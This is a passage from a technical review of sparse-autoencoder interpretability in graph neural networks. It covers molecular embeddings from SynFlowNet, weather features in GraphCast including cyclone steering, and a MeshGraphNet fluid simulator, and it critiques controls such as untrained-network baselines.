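The November version presents this contrast as evidence that SynFlowNet represents drug-likeness through simpler properties. In the later version, a linear probe on the original 256-number embedding explains 59% of the variance in drug-likeness, which weakens that argument. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from compressing the embedding into 128 units.

The second autoencoder is the 1,024-feature BatchTopK dictionary, with an average of 64 active features per molecule. Varshini and colleagues trained it five times from different random seeds. They had tried sparser settings of 8 and 16 active features, but between 85% and 97% of the dictionary's features died. With 64 active features and periodic resets, only 0.6% died. The sparser settings may have failed because there are only about 31 molecules per dictionary feature.

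The dictionary reconstructed the embeddings very accurately, with a normalised squared error (the error relative to the size of the embeddings) of about 0.0015. The baseline, a linear autoencoder with 128 units and an L1 penalty, had an error 1.75 times higher, at 0.0026, with a similar number of active units. Some of the improvement may come from BatchTopK, which doesn't shrink activations as an L1 penalty does, and not from the larger dictionary. A low error is also weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic data, and three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

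Varshini and colleagues also measured how much usable information the dictionary keeps. They trained linear probes for eleven properties: drug-likeness, molecular weight, size, polarity, lipophilicity, flexibility (the number of bonds that can rotate), a measure of ring count, and the presence of boron, a halogen, an aromatic ring or a urea group. Size is molecular weight on a different scale, so only ten of these are distinct. They compared the scores on the original embeddings with the scores on the sparse activations. The median property kept 98% of its score, but flexibility kept only 83%. Squared error gives little weight to a property that accounts for little of the embedding's variance, so a dictionary trained to minimise it can lose that property even when the reconstruction is nearly perfect.

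A linear probe predicted drug-likeness (QED) better from the 1,024 sparse activations than from the original 256-number embedding. The dictionary can't add information, but its activations are nonlinear functions of the embedding, and QED is a nonlinear function of simpler properties. The activations can therefore make QED easier for a linear probe to predict.

### Labelling functional groups

Testing features against chemistry requires labels for which molecules contain which groups. Varshini and colleagues generated them automatically with SMARTS (SMILES Arbitrary Target Specification), a notation for patterns of atoms and bonds. It extends SMILES, which writes a molecule as a line of text. Their pattern for urea is

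`[NX3][CX3](=[OX1])[NX3]`

Here `[NX3]` is a nitrogen with three connections and `[CX3]` is a carbon with three. The part in round brackets is an oxygen connected only to that carbon, by a double bond. The pattern ends with a second nitrogen bonded to the same carbon. The chemistry program RDKit then checks each molecule for a match. Researchers use the same kind of label for models that read molecules as text, as in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) and *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

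Some patterns match fewer molecules than their names suggest. In the SynFlowNet data, 22.5% of molecules contain a nitrile, which has a triple bond between carbon and nitrogen, but only 4.2% match "triple bond", so that pattern must leave out nitriles. The patterns for positively and negatively ionizable groups each match about 2.2% of molecules, although 23% contain a carboxylic acid, which readily becomes negative. These two patterns probably detect drawn charges, mostly in nitro groups, which occur in 2.1% of molecules and which chemists draw with one positive and one negative charge.

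Varshini and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of 40 patterns, again on the pooled embeddings. The table shows a selection. Average precision is the precision averaged over all possible cut-offs. Random guessing would score about the share of molecules that have the group.

| Group | Share of molecules | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorine | 32.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
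| Nitro group | 2.1% | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Benzene ring | 59.8% | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| Thiophene ring | 3.0% | 0.975 | 0.482 |
| Cyclopropane ring | 11.0% | 0.860 | 0.426 |
| Phenol | 5.0% | 0.856 | 0.256 |
| Ketone | 6.0% | 0.830 | 0.369 |

Thiophene has a slightly higher AUROC than benzene but a much lower average precision, another case where AUROC makes a probe for a rare pattern look better than it is. The harder groups tend to be those that depend on how common atoms are arranged. A fluorine atom can be recognised from its element alone, which is part of the input. A ketone is a carbon with a double bond to oxygen and two carbon neighbours, and amides, acids and esters contain the same carbon and oxygen with different neighbours. These probes had several layers, so their scores don't show that a group corresponds to a single direction, although the November version calls the groups "linearly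 decodable".

### Features for single halogens

For the dictionary features, the researchers used an enrichment test. They took the 30 molecules on which a feature was most active and 30 on which it was inactive, and compared the percentage of each group that contained a given substructure. A result counted if the two percentages differed by more than 30 points and the q-value was below 0.01. The q-value corrects for running many tests, so on average fewer than 1% of results below 0.01 should be false alarms.

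Of 3,959 tests, 280 passed. Since 3,959 is 107 × 37, Varshini and colleagues probably tested 37 substructures on each of the 107 features that their linear probes weighted most heavily. Those features would make up about a tenth of the dictionary.

The clearest results were separate features for fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine. For each feature, all 30 top molecules contained its element, compared with 0–17% of the molecules on which it was silent. Another feature responded to boron, which was in 27 of its 30 top molecules. Only 92 molecules in the dataset contain boron, so a random group of 30 would usually have none. One feature seemed to respond to the absence of a benzene ring, since none of its top molecules had one but 28 of the 30 molecules on which it was silent did. It might equally represent some other structure that tends to replace benzene.

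These results cover only each feature's strongest activations. An average feature is active on about 2,000 molecules, so the test leaves out more than 98% of the molecules that activate it. If the boron feature is active that often, at least 95% of the molecules that activate it have no boron. It could still be a good boron detector above some activation threshold, but an F1 score over the full dataset would be a better test of what the feature represents.

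### Removing one feature at a time

In the ablation experiment, Varshini and colleagues set one feature's activation to zero, decoded the embedding and applied the linear probes again without retraining them. They divided the damage to predictions of the target, the property they expected to change, by the average damage to predictions of the other properties. For the clearest features with large effects, this ratio was between 8 and 23. One feature had a ratio of 44, but ablating it lowered the target's $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) by only 0.014.

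The largest falls in $R^2$ were 1.67 and 2.20. A fall can exceed 1 because $R^2$ is negative when a probe predicts worse than always guessing the average. The effects were mostly specific. The ratios for these two features were 23 and 18, so $R^2$ for the other properties fell by about 0.07 and 0.12 on average.

The size of the effect follows from simple geometry. If $w_i$ is the feature's direction, $z_i$ its activation and $p$ the weights of a linear probe, removing the feature changes the probe's output by

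$$\Delta y = -z_i\,(p \cdot w_i)$$

For example, suppose a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 5, a polarity probe has the weights (1, 0.5), and a size probe has the weights (0.8, −0.6). Removing the feature lowers the polarity prediction by 5 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 5. The size prediction doesn't change, because 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

This calculation doesn't involve running SynFlowNet. A specific effect shows that a feature's direction lines up with one probe and is nearly perpendicular to most others, but not that the network uses that direction when it chooses a reaction. To test that, the researchers would have to put the changed embedding back into the network and generate new molecules. They never did, and they no longer can, because the trained weights (the checkpoint) are lost and only the embeddings remain. Someone could train SynFlowNet again, but the new network would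 need a new dictionary. Varshini and colleagues therefore don't claim that these features can steer molecule design.

### Few directions recur

The researchers matched each feature in one dictionary with the most similar direction in another to see whether the five training runs had found the same features. The average cosine was 0.237, compared with 0.214 for random dictionaries of the same size, so most of the matches were about as good as chance. Random pairs never reached a cosine of 0.5, but 2.71% of the features did (about 28 in a dictionary of 1,024), and 0.97% exceeded 0.7 (about 10).

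Dictionaries for language models also vary between runs, but less. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other run. By that stricter standard, two runs shared 42% of their features on the small model Pythia 160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it. They trained their Pythia dictionaries on 8 billion tokens, so the small number of molecules probably explains much of SynFlowNet's low figure.

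Individual feature numbers are therefore meaningless outside one run. It's less clear whether different runs find features for the same chemistry. Two dictionaries could each have a fluorine feature that points in a different direction, because molecules with fluorine also differ from others in other ways, and each dictionary could pick up a different mixture of those differences. In a partial parallel, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five seeds for GraphCast in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* and found that individual features changed but their overall organisation recurred. Varshini and colleagues report the halogen features for one representative run and don't say whether these belong to the small stable group. Repeating the enrichment test on all five dictionaries would show whether each has its own fluorine feature.

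### Probe scores without a trained network

The linear probes on the original embeddings had high scores, including an $R^2$ of 0.996 for size and an AUROC of 1.000 for halogens. Varshini and colleagues checked these results in four ways.

The first check was to shuffle the labels, because a probe that can memorise its training data might score well even on random labels. The AUROC fell to between 0.49 and 0.52, which is close to chance, so the original scores reflect real information in the embeddings.

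Next they gave the probes standard RDKit measurements and a fingerprint called ECFP4, both computed without a neural network. A fixed procedure builds the fingerprint by finding the neighbourhoods within two bonds of each atom and recording each one as a 1 in a long row of zeros. For each target, they removed any measurement that would give the answer away, such as the number of halogens when the probe had to detect halogens.

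SynFlowNet's embedding beat this baseline by at most 0.036, on the ring-count measure. It was behind by 0.026 on drug-likeness, 0.073 on lipophilicity, 0.077 on urea and 0.202 on flexibility. Such fingerprints are generally hard to beat. *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (2025) compares 28 pretrained models on 25 datasets. Only one was better than ECFP fingerprints in practice, and it wasn't clearly superior on further datasets.

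SynFlowNet's embedding did better against the baseline when the test molecules were less like the training molecules. A molecule's scaffold is its ring systems and the chains that connect them. Molecules from one generator often share scaffolds, so a random split can put near-copies in both the training and test sets. The researchers therefore repeated the probes with no scaffold shared between the two sets. The embedding's scores barely changed, but the baseline's score for drug-likeness dropped below the embedding's. The embedding now led on six of the eleven properties, tied on two and trailed on three.

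The last control weakens the case that SynFlowNet had learned something more general than a fingerprint. Varshini and colleagues ran the same 32,054 molecules through the same network with random weights and trained the same probes. The table gives the $R^2$ for drug-likeness.

| Input to the probe | Random split | Scaffold split |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SynFlowNet | 0.586 | 0.587 |
| RDKit measurements and fingerprint | 0.612 | 0.568 |
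| Untrained network | 0.581 | not tested |

Training improved the drug-likeness score by 0.005, well within the variation between probe runs. The largest gain was 0.036, for flexibility, and the untrained network did slightly better on size and molecular weight. The control used only one set of random weights and the random split, so small differences between the networks are uncertain. It also didn't test whether an untrained network would keep its scores on new scaffolds, though nothing suggests they would drop.

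### Why random weights are enough

An untrained network still receives the atoms and bonds, and random weights scramble this information without destroying it. Take the three carbons and one oxygen of cyclopropanol again, with attributes (1, 0) for carbon and (0, 1) for oxygen. The average over the atoms is (0.75, 0.25). Suppose that a layer with random weights turns $(c, o)$ into

$$(0.3c - 1.2o,\ \ 0.9c + 0.4o)$$

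which gives (−0.075, 0.775). Neither number means anything on its own. But a probe with weights −0.75 and 0.25 returns exactly 0.25, the share of oxygen, and it does so for any mixture of carbon and oxygen. Real networks have nonlinear steps as well, but they also have many more dimensions, which makes it easier for a probe to find a suitable combination.

Kipf and Welling had already noted that a GCN with random weights can be a powerful feature extractor, and on a small social network its embeddings were comparable to DeepWalk's. For molecules, *Convolutional Networks on Graphs for Learning Molecular Fingerprints* (2015) shows that a GNN with large random weights predicts properties about as well as circular fingerprints, the family that includes ECFP4. This similarity makes sense because message passing and circular fingerprints both collect information about an atom's surroundings step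 by step.

The SynFlowNet result had a close precedent. In *Probing Graph Representations* (2023), Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski trained six networks to predict an electronic property of molecules, then compared them with untrained copies. The table gives the linear probes' average AUROC for functional groups and rings, and their average $R^2$ for measures of three-dimensional shape. The last four networks are graph transformers.

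| Network | Groups, untrained | Groups, trained | Shape, untrained | Shape, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.905 | 0.925 | no result | no result |
| GIN | 0.897 | 0.799 | −0.55 | −139.4 |
| Graphormer | 0.975 | 0.965 | −0.28 | 0.42 |
| GRPE | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| GraphGPS | 0.981 | 0.971 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| TokenGT | 0.963 | 0.993 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

Four of the six networks did slightly or clearly better on functional groups without training, but training greatly helped three of the four graph transformers on shape. None of the networks received three-dimensional coordinates, so they had to infer shape from the atoms and bonds. Probes can evidently detect learning, but only if the property isn't already easy to extract from the input.

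All eleven SynFlowNet properties fail this condition, because RDKit computes each of them directly from the molecular graph. The control therefore shows that high probe scores aren't enough to conclude that training taught the network chemistry, but it doesn't show that training taught it nothing. Only the trained network can design molecules with high rewards, so training changed something important that these probes don't measure. A more promising target for a probe might be the reward that an unfinished molecule is likely to lead to, since the network has to learn that to choose good reactions.

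### The missing dictionary

Varshini and colleagues ran the untrained control only on the eleven linear probes, not on the 40 functional-group probes. They didn't train a dictionary on the untrained network's embeddings either, so nobody knows whether such a dictionary would also have separate features for fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine.

There is good reason to suspect that it would. An atom's element is part of the input, and the untrained network keeps enough of that information for a linear probe to detect halogens almost perfectly. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that, in language models, dictionaries from untrained networks often scored about as well as those from trained ones on standard measures, including how well a written description predicts where a feature is active. But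 the features from untrained networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, much as a fluorine feature responds to one element, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

However, embeddings with equal probe scores can still produce different dictionaries. If training stretched the embedding tenfold along the polarity direction, a probe could divide its weight by ten and score the same as before. A dictionary would probably devote more features to polarity, because errors along that direction would add more to the reconstruction loss. Training could therefore have reorganised the embedding in ways that a dictionary would reveal but these probes can't detect. MacMillan and Ouellette did train a dictionary on an untrained copy of GraphCast, but they compared the features only by eye.

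For SynFlowNet, researchers could compare the two dictionaries quantitatively by running the same enrichment test on both, with several seeds for each, and counting how many features respond to arrangements of atoms rather than single elements. They would not need the lost checkpoint, because Varshini and colleagues have released the embeddings of both networks.

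## Weather: features in GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette had about 580,000 GraphCast node embeddings for each feature in their dictionary, compared with about 31 molecules per feature for Varshini and colleagues. They could also compare features with maps of real storms, and change a feature inside the running model to see how the forecast changed. Such changes were impossible in SynFlowNet because its checkpoint had been lost.

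### The grid and the mesh

GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. For longer forecasts, it uses its own predictions as input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The weather data lie on a latitude-longitude grid of just over a million points. Each point has 227 values: five for the surface and six, such as temperature, wind and humidity, at each of 37 pressure levels. The training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

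In each forecast step, an encoder runs one round of message passing from the grid points to the nodes of a coarser mesh that covers the globe evenly. A processor then runs 16 rounds on the mesh, each with its own weights. Finally, a decoder passes the results back to the grid in one round and adds them to the latest weather state.

The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Dividing each triangle into four adds a node in the middle of every edge, and six such divisions give the 40,962 nodes. GraphCast keeps the edges from every stage, so its links range from about 7,000 km down to about 110 km, and information can cross the globe in a few rounds. A node has six neighbours at the stage that introduced it (five if it is an original corner) and as many again at each later stage. The nodes therefore differ greatly in how well connected they are:

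| Division that added the nodes | Number of nodes | Neighbours per node |
|---|---|---|
| None (original corners) | 12 | 35 |
| First | 30 | 36 |
| Second | 120 | 30 |
| Third | 480 | 24 |
| Fourth | 1,920 | 18 |
| Fifth | 7,680 | 12 |
| Sixth | 30,720 | 6 |

### A dictionary for layer 8

MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast for one step from each six-hourly state in 40 years of ERA5 data and recorded the node embeddings. They mostly analyzed layer 8 of the 16 processor layers, where each embedding has 512 numbers. Their main SAE has 4,096 features, of which TopK keeps 32 active at each node. They also tried dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 features with 16 to 256 active. The loss took at least 20 years of data to level off. Features stayed dead for longer in sparser dictionaries, and in some of these dictionaries, some features never became active, even with the extra loss that Gao and colleagues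 recommend.

They chose layer 8 because it is in the middle, and later work indicates that it holds a partly finished forecast. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, learned a linear map (plus an offset) from each layer's embeddings to those of the last layer, then ran the decoder on the result. With all 16 rounds skipped, the squared error for most variables was 30–70% of the error from assuming that the weather stays the same. Each round they included reduced the error further, with broad corrections first and finer detail later. Liu and colleagues found a related shift in their cyclone features. Up to layer 7, the best feature matched a storm's present position at least as well as its position six hours later, and from layer 8 on it matched the later position better.

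### Daily and seasonal features

Some weather repeats on a known schedule, so MacMillan and Ouellette looked at how each feature's global average activation varies over time. On average, the features show clear peaks at periods of a year, half a year, a day and half a day. The shorter periods arise when a feature is active in more than one part of the world. For example, a feature for polar winds in winter would be active around January in the north and around July in the south.

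One feature is active over hot deserts and moves north and south with the seasons. Another is active over rainforests during the day. A third follows the intertropical convergence zone, the band of heavy rain near the equator, and a fourth is active where that rain is missing. Other strongly periodic features have no obvious meaning.

GraphCast's input includes the time of day, the time of year, the incoming sunlight, the position of each point and whether it is land or sea, so a daily or yearly rhythm in a feature isn't evidence that the model learned anything. MacMillan and Ouellette confirmed this by training an SAE on a copy of GraphCast with random weights and finding that the SAE's features also had daily and seasonal peaks.

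They then drew maps of the 20 most active features from each dictionary. Those from the trained network looked more like weather, while those from the untrained one were mostly active in fixed regions of the globe. This is encouraging, but they judged the maps only by eye. The cyclone test described below would have been a suitable way to score both dictionaries, but they report its result only for the trained network. A cyclone appears in the input as low pressure and strong winds, and random layers can preserve much of their input, as SynFlowNet showed. The dictionary from the untrained network might therefore contain a cyclone feature too.

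*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) compared SAEs trained on embeddings of satellite images with SAEs whose decoder directions were random and fixed. Both kinds had features that each matched few land-cover types and varied over short distances, so sparsity alone produced these appealing properties. The learned dictionaries reconstructed the embeddings much better, leaving an eighth as much variance unexplained on one of the two sets. This control randomises the dictionary, not the network. The same kind of comparison could be made with GraphCast's two dictionaries.

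### Sea ice

More surprisingly, two of the seasonal features follow the extent of sea ice through the year, one in the Arctic and the other in the Antarctic. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from other variables, but they stress that they have shown only a correlation.

The feature might track cold air rather than sea ice. Air over ice is usually much colder than air over open water, and GraphCast receives the air temperature two metres above the surface along with the land-sea mask. A feature for very cold air over the ocean would therefore grow and shrink with the ice. Even a feature that depended only on latitude and the time of year would correlate with ice extent. Comparing years of unusually low ice with ordinary years would show whether the feature follows the ice or only the season. Ablating the feature and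 checking the temperature forecast near the ice edge would test whether GraphCast uses it.

### Features that follow the mesh

Some features in the dictionary have little to do with the weather. Their average activation traces out the nodes and lines of GraphCast's mesh, and MacMillan and Ouellette call them grid-locked. They probably arise because GraphCast sums the messages each node receives. A node with 36 neighbours adds up 36 messages, some from thousands of kilometres away, while the node next to it may add up only six. If all the messages were identical, the first sum would be six times as large as the second. The SAE treats all nodes alike, so it can reduce its reconstruction error by dedicating a feature to this regular difference.

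This failure occurs only in networks that use the same graph for every input. In a molecule, the number of neighbours an atom has is part of the input, so a feature for well-connected atoms describes the input. GraphCast's designers chose its mesh, which stays the same in every forecast, so a feature that is always active at the same nodes contains no information about the current weather. Such a feature can still score well on reconstruction error and sparsity, so these metrics won't detect the problem.

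One way to detect it is to move the weather while leaving the mesh in place. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, did this with MacMillan and Ouellette's dictionary. They rotated the atmosphere around the Earth's axis by five different angles and calculated

$$s = \text{corr}(\text{new activation},\ \text{old activation at the same nodes}) - \text{corr}(\text{new activation},\ \text{old activation moved with the weather})$$

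A feature with correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8, which means it stayed on the mesh. A cyclone feature should move with the storm and so get a negative score. Six features scored at least 0.5 at every angle.

Gu and Last also ablated these features during two-day forecasts. Removing one of them raised the global error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of forecast quality, by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing another feature with similar coverage had almost no effect. Many of the other grid-locked features had smaller effects than the first, especially those that covered fewer nodes. Gu and Last conclude that a feature can be important to the forecast without having physical meaning. However, a feature that hardly varies acts much like a constant offset, and later layers were trained with that offset present, so setting it to zero could raise the error even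 if the feature carried no information. Replacing the activation with its usual value at each node would be a fairer test.

The mesh can also produce visible patterns in the forecasts. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports faint honeycomb patterns in a newer model's output that match its processor's mesh, and *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes similar hexagons in its rain forecasts. Whether grid-locked features contribute to these patterns is an open question.

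### Finding tropical cyclones

For specific events, MacMillan and Ouellette used a dataset of global masks built from crowdsourced labels. Each mask is a map that marks every point as inside or outside a tropical cyclone. They projected the masks for 2019–2021 onto the mesh using the same geometric links as the encoder. This projection can give a node at the edge of a cyclone a value between 0 and 1, and they counted such nodes as outside.

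They then trained a separate probe for each feature:

$$p = \sigma(a z + b)$$

where $z$ is the feature's activation at a node, $p$ is the predicted probability of a cyclone there, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $a$ and $b$ are learned. With a single input, the probe can do little more than choose a cut-off for the activation. The loss gives the cyclone nodes as a group the same weight as all the others, because otherwise a probe could do well by never predicting a cyclone.

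The best feature had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best of the 512 neurons. On maps, the feature's activation followed Hurricane Ida and Typhoon Hagibis, and its average covered all the major ocean basins where cyclones form.

An F1 score of 0.48 is good for a class this rare. There are about 10,000 negatives for every positive, so labelling every node a cyclone would give an F1 of only 0.0002. If precision and recall were both 0.48, the feature would wrongly flag only about one in 19,000 non-cyclone nodes. But a feature that detects every cyclone node and makes about two false detections for each correct one would have the same F1.

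At that ratio, an average of about four of the 40,962 nodes are inside a cyclone at any time. If a feature is active at those four nodes and at eight more around them, it detects the storm, but its precision is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.5. Treating edge nodes as negatives makes this kind of error more likely. The score of 0.48 might therefore reflect outlines that are too wide rather than missed storms. Counting how many storms the feature detects, and how many of its detections match no storm, would show whether this is the case.

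A single neuron is also an easy baseline to beat. A threshold on an input such as surface pressure, or on a simple quantity computed from the inputs such as vorticity (the local spin of the wind), would be harder to beat. Varshini and colleagues made a similar comparison between SynFlowNet and RDKit measurements. MacMillan and Ouellette raise the possibility that an apparent hurricane feature is only a threshold on vorticity.

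The cyclone result replicates. Liu and colleagues trained new SAEs with the same settings and used different reference data, namely recorded storm positions and the area of gale-force winds around each. They calculated F1 at each time, counting any activation above zero as a detection, and took the median. Across five seeds, the best feature scored between 0.345 and 0.512. Every run had a feature that tracked cyclones to some degree, but how well it did so depended on the random seed. In the best run, the second-best feature scored only 0.203, but in another run it trailed the best by just 0.027, so no single feature clearly stood out there.

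The match also varies over a storm's life. For Hurricane Dorian, F1 reached 0.846 when the storm was intense, but the feature was weak while the storm was forming and faded before the storm ended. The feature seems to represent well-organised cyclones better than cyclones in general. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) also found a typhoon feature in SONNY, a weather model based on a transformer instead of a GNN.

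Dictionaries of 2,048 and 4,096 features gave the best cyclone scores. MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that larger dictionaries split the cyclone concept into separate features for different regions. Each regional feature would score poorly because it would miss most of the world's cyclones, even if the features together were accurate.

### Atmospheric rivers and blocking

The dataset also has masks for atmospheric rivers, long narrow bands of air that carry water vapour away from the tropics. Features had a much smaller advantage over neurons here than for cyclones. The best neuron reached an F1 of 0.30, and the best feature beat it in all but one of the dictionaries. MacMillan and Ouellette think the advantage was smaller because atmospheric rivers closely follow the amount of vapour in the air. Humidity is one of GraphCast's inputs, and simpler methods can find it. Tempest, Beylich and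 Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, took embeddings from a region of Africa in a smaller version of GraphCast and calculated the direction along which they varied most. On a world map, that direction resembled humidity near the surface.

The river feature that MacMillan and Ouellette illustrate seems to represent more than moisture. During a storm on the US west coast in February 2019, its activation resembled vapour transport, which also depends on wind, more closely than it resembled the amount of vapour.

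No dictionary had a good feature for atmospheric blocking, in which an area of high pressure stays in place for days and diverts other weather around it. The best F1 was 0.1. This may be partly because GraphCast takes only two states, six hours apart, as input, while blocking is partly defined by how long it lasts.

### Steering a hurricane

A good match with cyclones doesn't show that GraphCast uses the feature. MacMillan and Ouellette tested this by changing its activation during a forecast. At every node, their procedure is:

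1. Run GraphCast up to layer 8 and take the embedding $x$.
2. Encode $x$ with the SAE, decode it to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and save the error $x - \hat{x}$.
3. Multiply the cyclone feature's activation $z_f$ by $1 + \gamma$, leave the other activations alone, and decode again.
4. Add the saved error to the result, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
5. Feed the forecast back in as input and repeat for the next six hours.

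Without the fourth step, even $\gamma = 0$ would change the forecast, because the reconstruction is imperfect at all 40,962 nodes. The damage could build up over 40 steps, and nobody could separate it from the effect of the feature. With the error added back, everything cancels except the intended change:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \gamma\, z_f\, w_f$$

where $w_f$ is the feature's direction. In the earlier example, the embedding (3, 4.5) activated the feature (0.6, 0.8) at 5.4. The reconstruction was (3.24, 4.32), so the error is (−0.24, 0.18). With $\gamma = 0.5$, the activation rises to 8.1 and the decoder returns (4.86, 6.48). Adding the error gives (4.62, 6.66), which is the original embedding plus 2.7 times the feature's direction. The formula also shows that nodes where the feature is inactive don't change, so this method can strengthen or weaken an existing cyclone but can't insert a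 new one into calm weather.

MacMillan and Ouellette started a ten-day forecast on 28 August 2021, as Hurricane Ida began to intensify quickly. They tried seven values of $\gamma$ from −0.5 to 0.5. Higher values produced stronger winds and lower pressure at the storm's centre. At every value except 0.5, the storm kept roughly the same path and weakened after reaching land. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it grew out of control, probably through a feedback loop in which a stronger storm activates the feature more and the next step multiplies that larger activation by 1.5 again. They report that every other cyclone they tested responded similarly.

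### Do the steered storms obey physics?

A steered forecast could combine faster winds and lower pressure in a way that no real storm could, so MacMillan and Ouellette checked three physical relations.

One is hydrostatic balance, in which the pressure difference between two heights supports the weight of the air between them. Another is conservation of mass, which requires air that flows together horizontally to move up or down. Both held approximately for moderate values of $\gamma$. Neither is exact to begin with, since ERA5 deviates somewhat from hydrostatic balance.

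The third relation, gradient wind balance, is specific to rotating storms:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of equal pressure, $r$ is the distance from the eye, $v$ is the wind speed around it, $g$ is gravity and $f$ depends on latitude. The left side is the inward pull from the pressure difference. The right side is the centrifugal force plus the effect of the Earth's rotation. At Ida's latitude, a wind of 50 metres per second 50 km from the eye requires the pressure surface to rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre. If the wind is 10% faster, the slope has to be about 20% steeper. MacMillan and Ouellette calculated the wind implied by each steered storm's pressure field. For intermediate values of $\gamma$, it closely matched the forecast wind.

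This makes the steered storms credible, but it may reflect GraphCast more than the feature. Eight more rounds of message passing and the decoder follow the change at layer 8. Beylich and colleagues found that in an ordinary forecast, wind and pressure at smaller scales come closer to balance with each round. The later layers could therefore turn many kinds of disturbance into a balanced storm, a possibility that MacMillan and Ouellette mention and call self-repair.

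### Follow-up tests with controls

MacMillan and Ouellette didn't report the effect of changing another feature or pushing the embeddings in a random direction. Gu and Last added controls. They tested one feature associated with convection (rising moist air) and one associated with vorticity near the surface, in seven storms that intensified rapidly. They removed only the part of the activation above its normal level for that place and season, within 1,500 km of the storm's starting position.

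Removing this excess from the convection feature weakened the storms, whose central pressure fell by a median of 2.5 hPa less. For the vorticity feature, the median was 3.0 hPa. Removing control features that were active about as often worldwide changed the pressure by less than 0.1 hPa. This control is weaker than it appears because, inside the storms, those features were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so removing them hardly altered the embeddings. Random changes of equal size are a stricter control, but Gu and Last ran these only for a group of three convection features and don't give the results.

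They also tried to improve forecasts with steering, since GraphCast tends to underestimate storms that intensify rapidly. Amplifying the convection feature reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51% when they chose the best steering strength for each storm in hindsight. For a fairer test, they chose the steering strength for each storm using the other six, and compared this with a simple correction that adds the average error of those six storms to the forecast pressure.

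| Method | Median error in central pressure (hPa) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified GraphCast | about 6.5 |
| Convection feature amplified | 7.4 |
| Vorticity feature amplified | 2.5 |
| Simple correction | 2.3 |

The convection feature no longer helped, because the best steering strength varied too much between storms. The vorticity feature still helped, but no more than the simple correction. Steering changes the whole simulated storm, however, and not just one reported number as the correction does. All these errors are relative to ERA5, whose central pressures for these seven storms are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements, so a forecast could match ERA5 perfectly and still greatly underestimate the real hurricane's intensity.

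## Fluid flow: features in mesh-based simulators

Steering GraphCast made a hurricane stronger or weaker. Simulations of oscillating flows often need their timing corrected instead, because they can produce the right vortices at the wrong times. Two papers from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study how the network MeshGraphNet simulates such a flow. Hu and Liu (2025), in *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on the network's embeddings and compared the features with the flow. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, used SAE features to shift the timing of the network's predictions.

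MeshGraphNet is a GNN that predicts how a physical system changes over time on a mesh. In a fluid, each node is a point with a velocity and a type (fluid, wall, inflow or outflow), and each edge records the relative position of the nodes it joins. Each node and edge has an embedding of 128 numbers. After nine rounds of message passing, a small decoder network uses each node's final embedding to predict its velocity at the next time step. Like GraphCast, MeshGraphNet uses its own predictions as input for longer simulations. It is a much faster substitute for conventional computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which solves the equations of motion numerically.

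Both papers use the CylinderFlow dataset, in which fluid flows through a two-dimensional channel past a cylinder whose size and position vary between simulations. Vortices break away from alternating sides of the cylinder and drift downstream, a process called vortex shedding.

### How sparse the dictionary is

The SAE has 1,024 features and an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.0003$. Hu and Liu don't report how many features are active at a node, but Hu and colleagues used the same settings and found that about 87.6% of activations were zero. This means about 127 features were active per node, almost as many as the 128 numbers in the embedding.

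Using 127 active features to describe a 128-number embedding is very loose sparsity. GraphCast's dictionary, by comparison, describes a 512-number embedding with 32 features. Any 128 independent directions can reconstruct every 128-number embedding exactly if negative coefficients are allowed, so a good reconstruction with 127 active features would be little evidence that the dictionary had found the right features.

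### Matching features to the flow

Hu and Liu ranked the features by the variation, average or entropy of their activations, where entropy measures how evenly the values were spread over a histogram. They then added up the activations of the top-ranked features at each node and marked the nodes with the largest totals. The top 20 nodes lay on the cylinder's surface. The top 85 also included the inlet, outlet and walls, and the top 300 filled the wake behind the cylinder.

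Hu and Liu interpret this order as a hierarchy of physical importance. However, each node's type is part of the input, so features that mark the cylinder and the walls could just copy it. Features that mark the wake are more informative because its vortices move.

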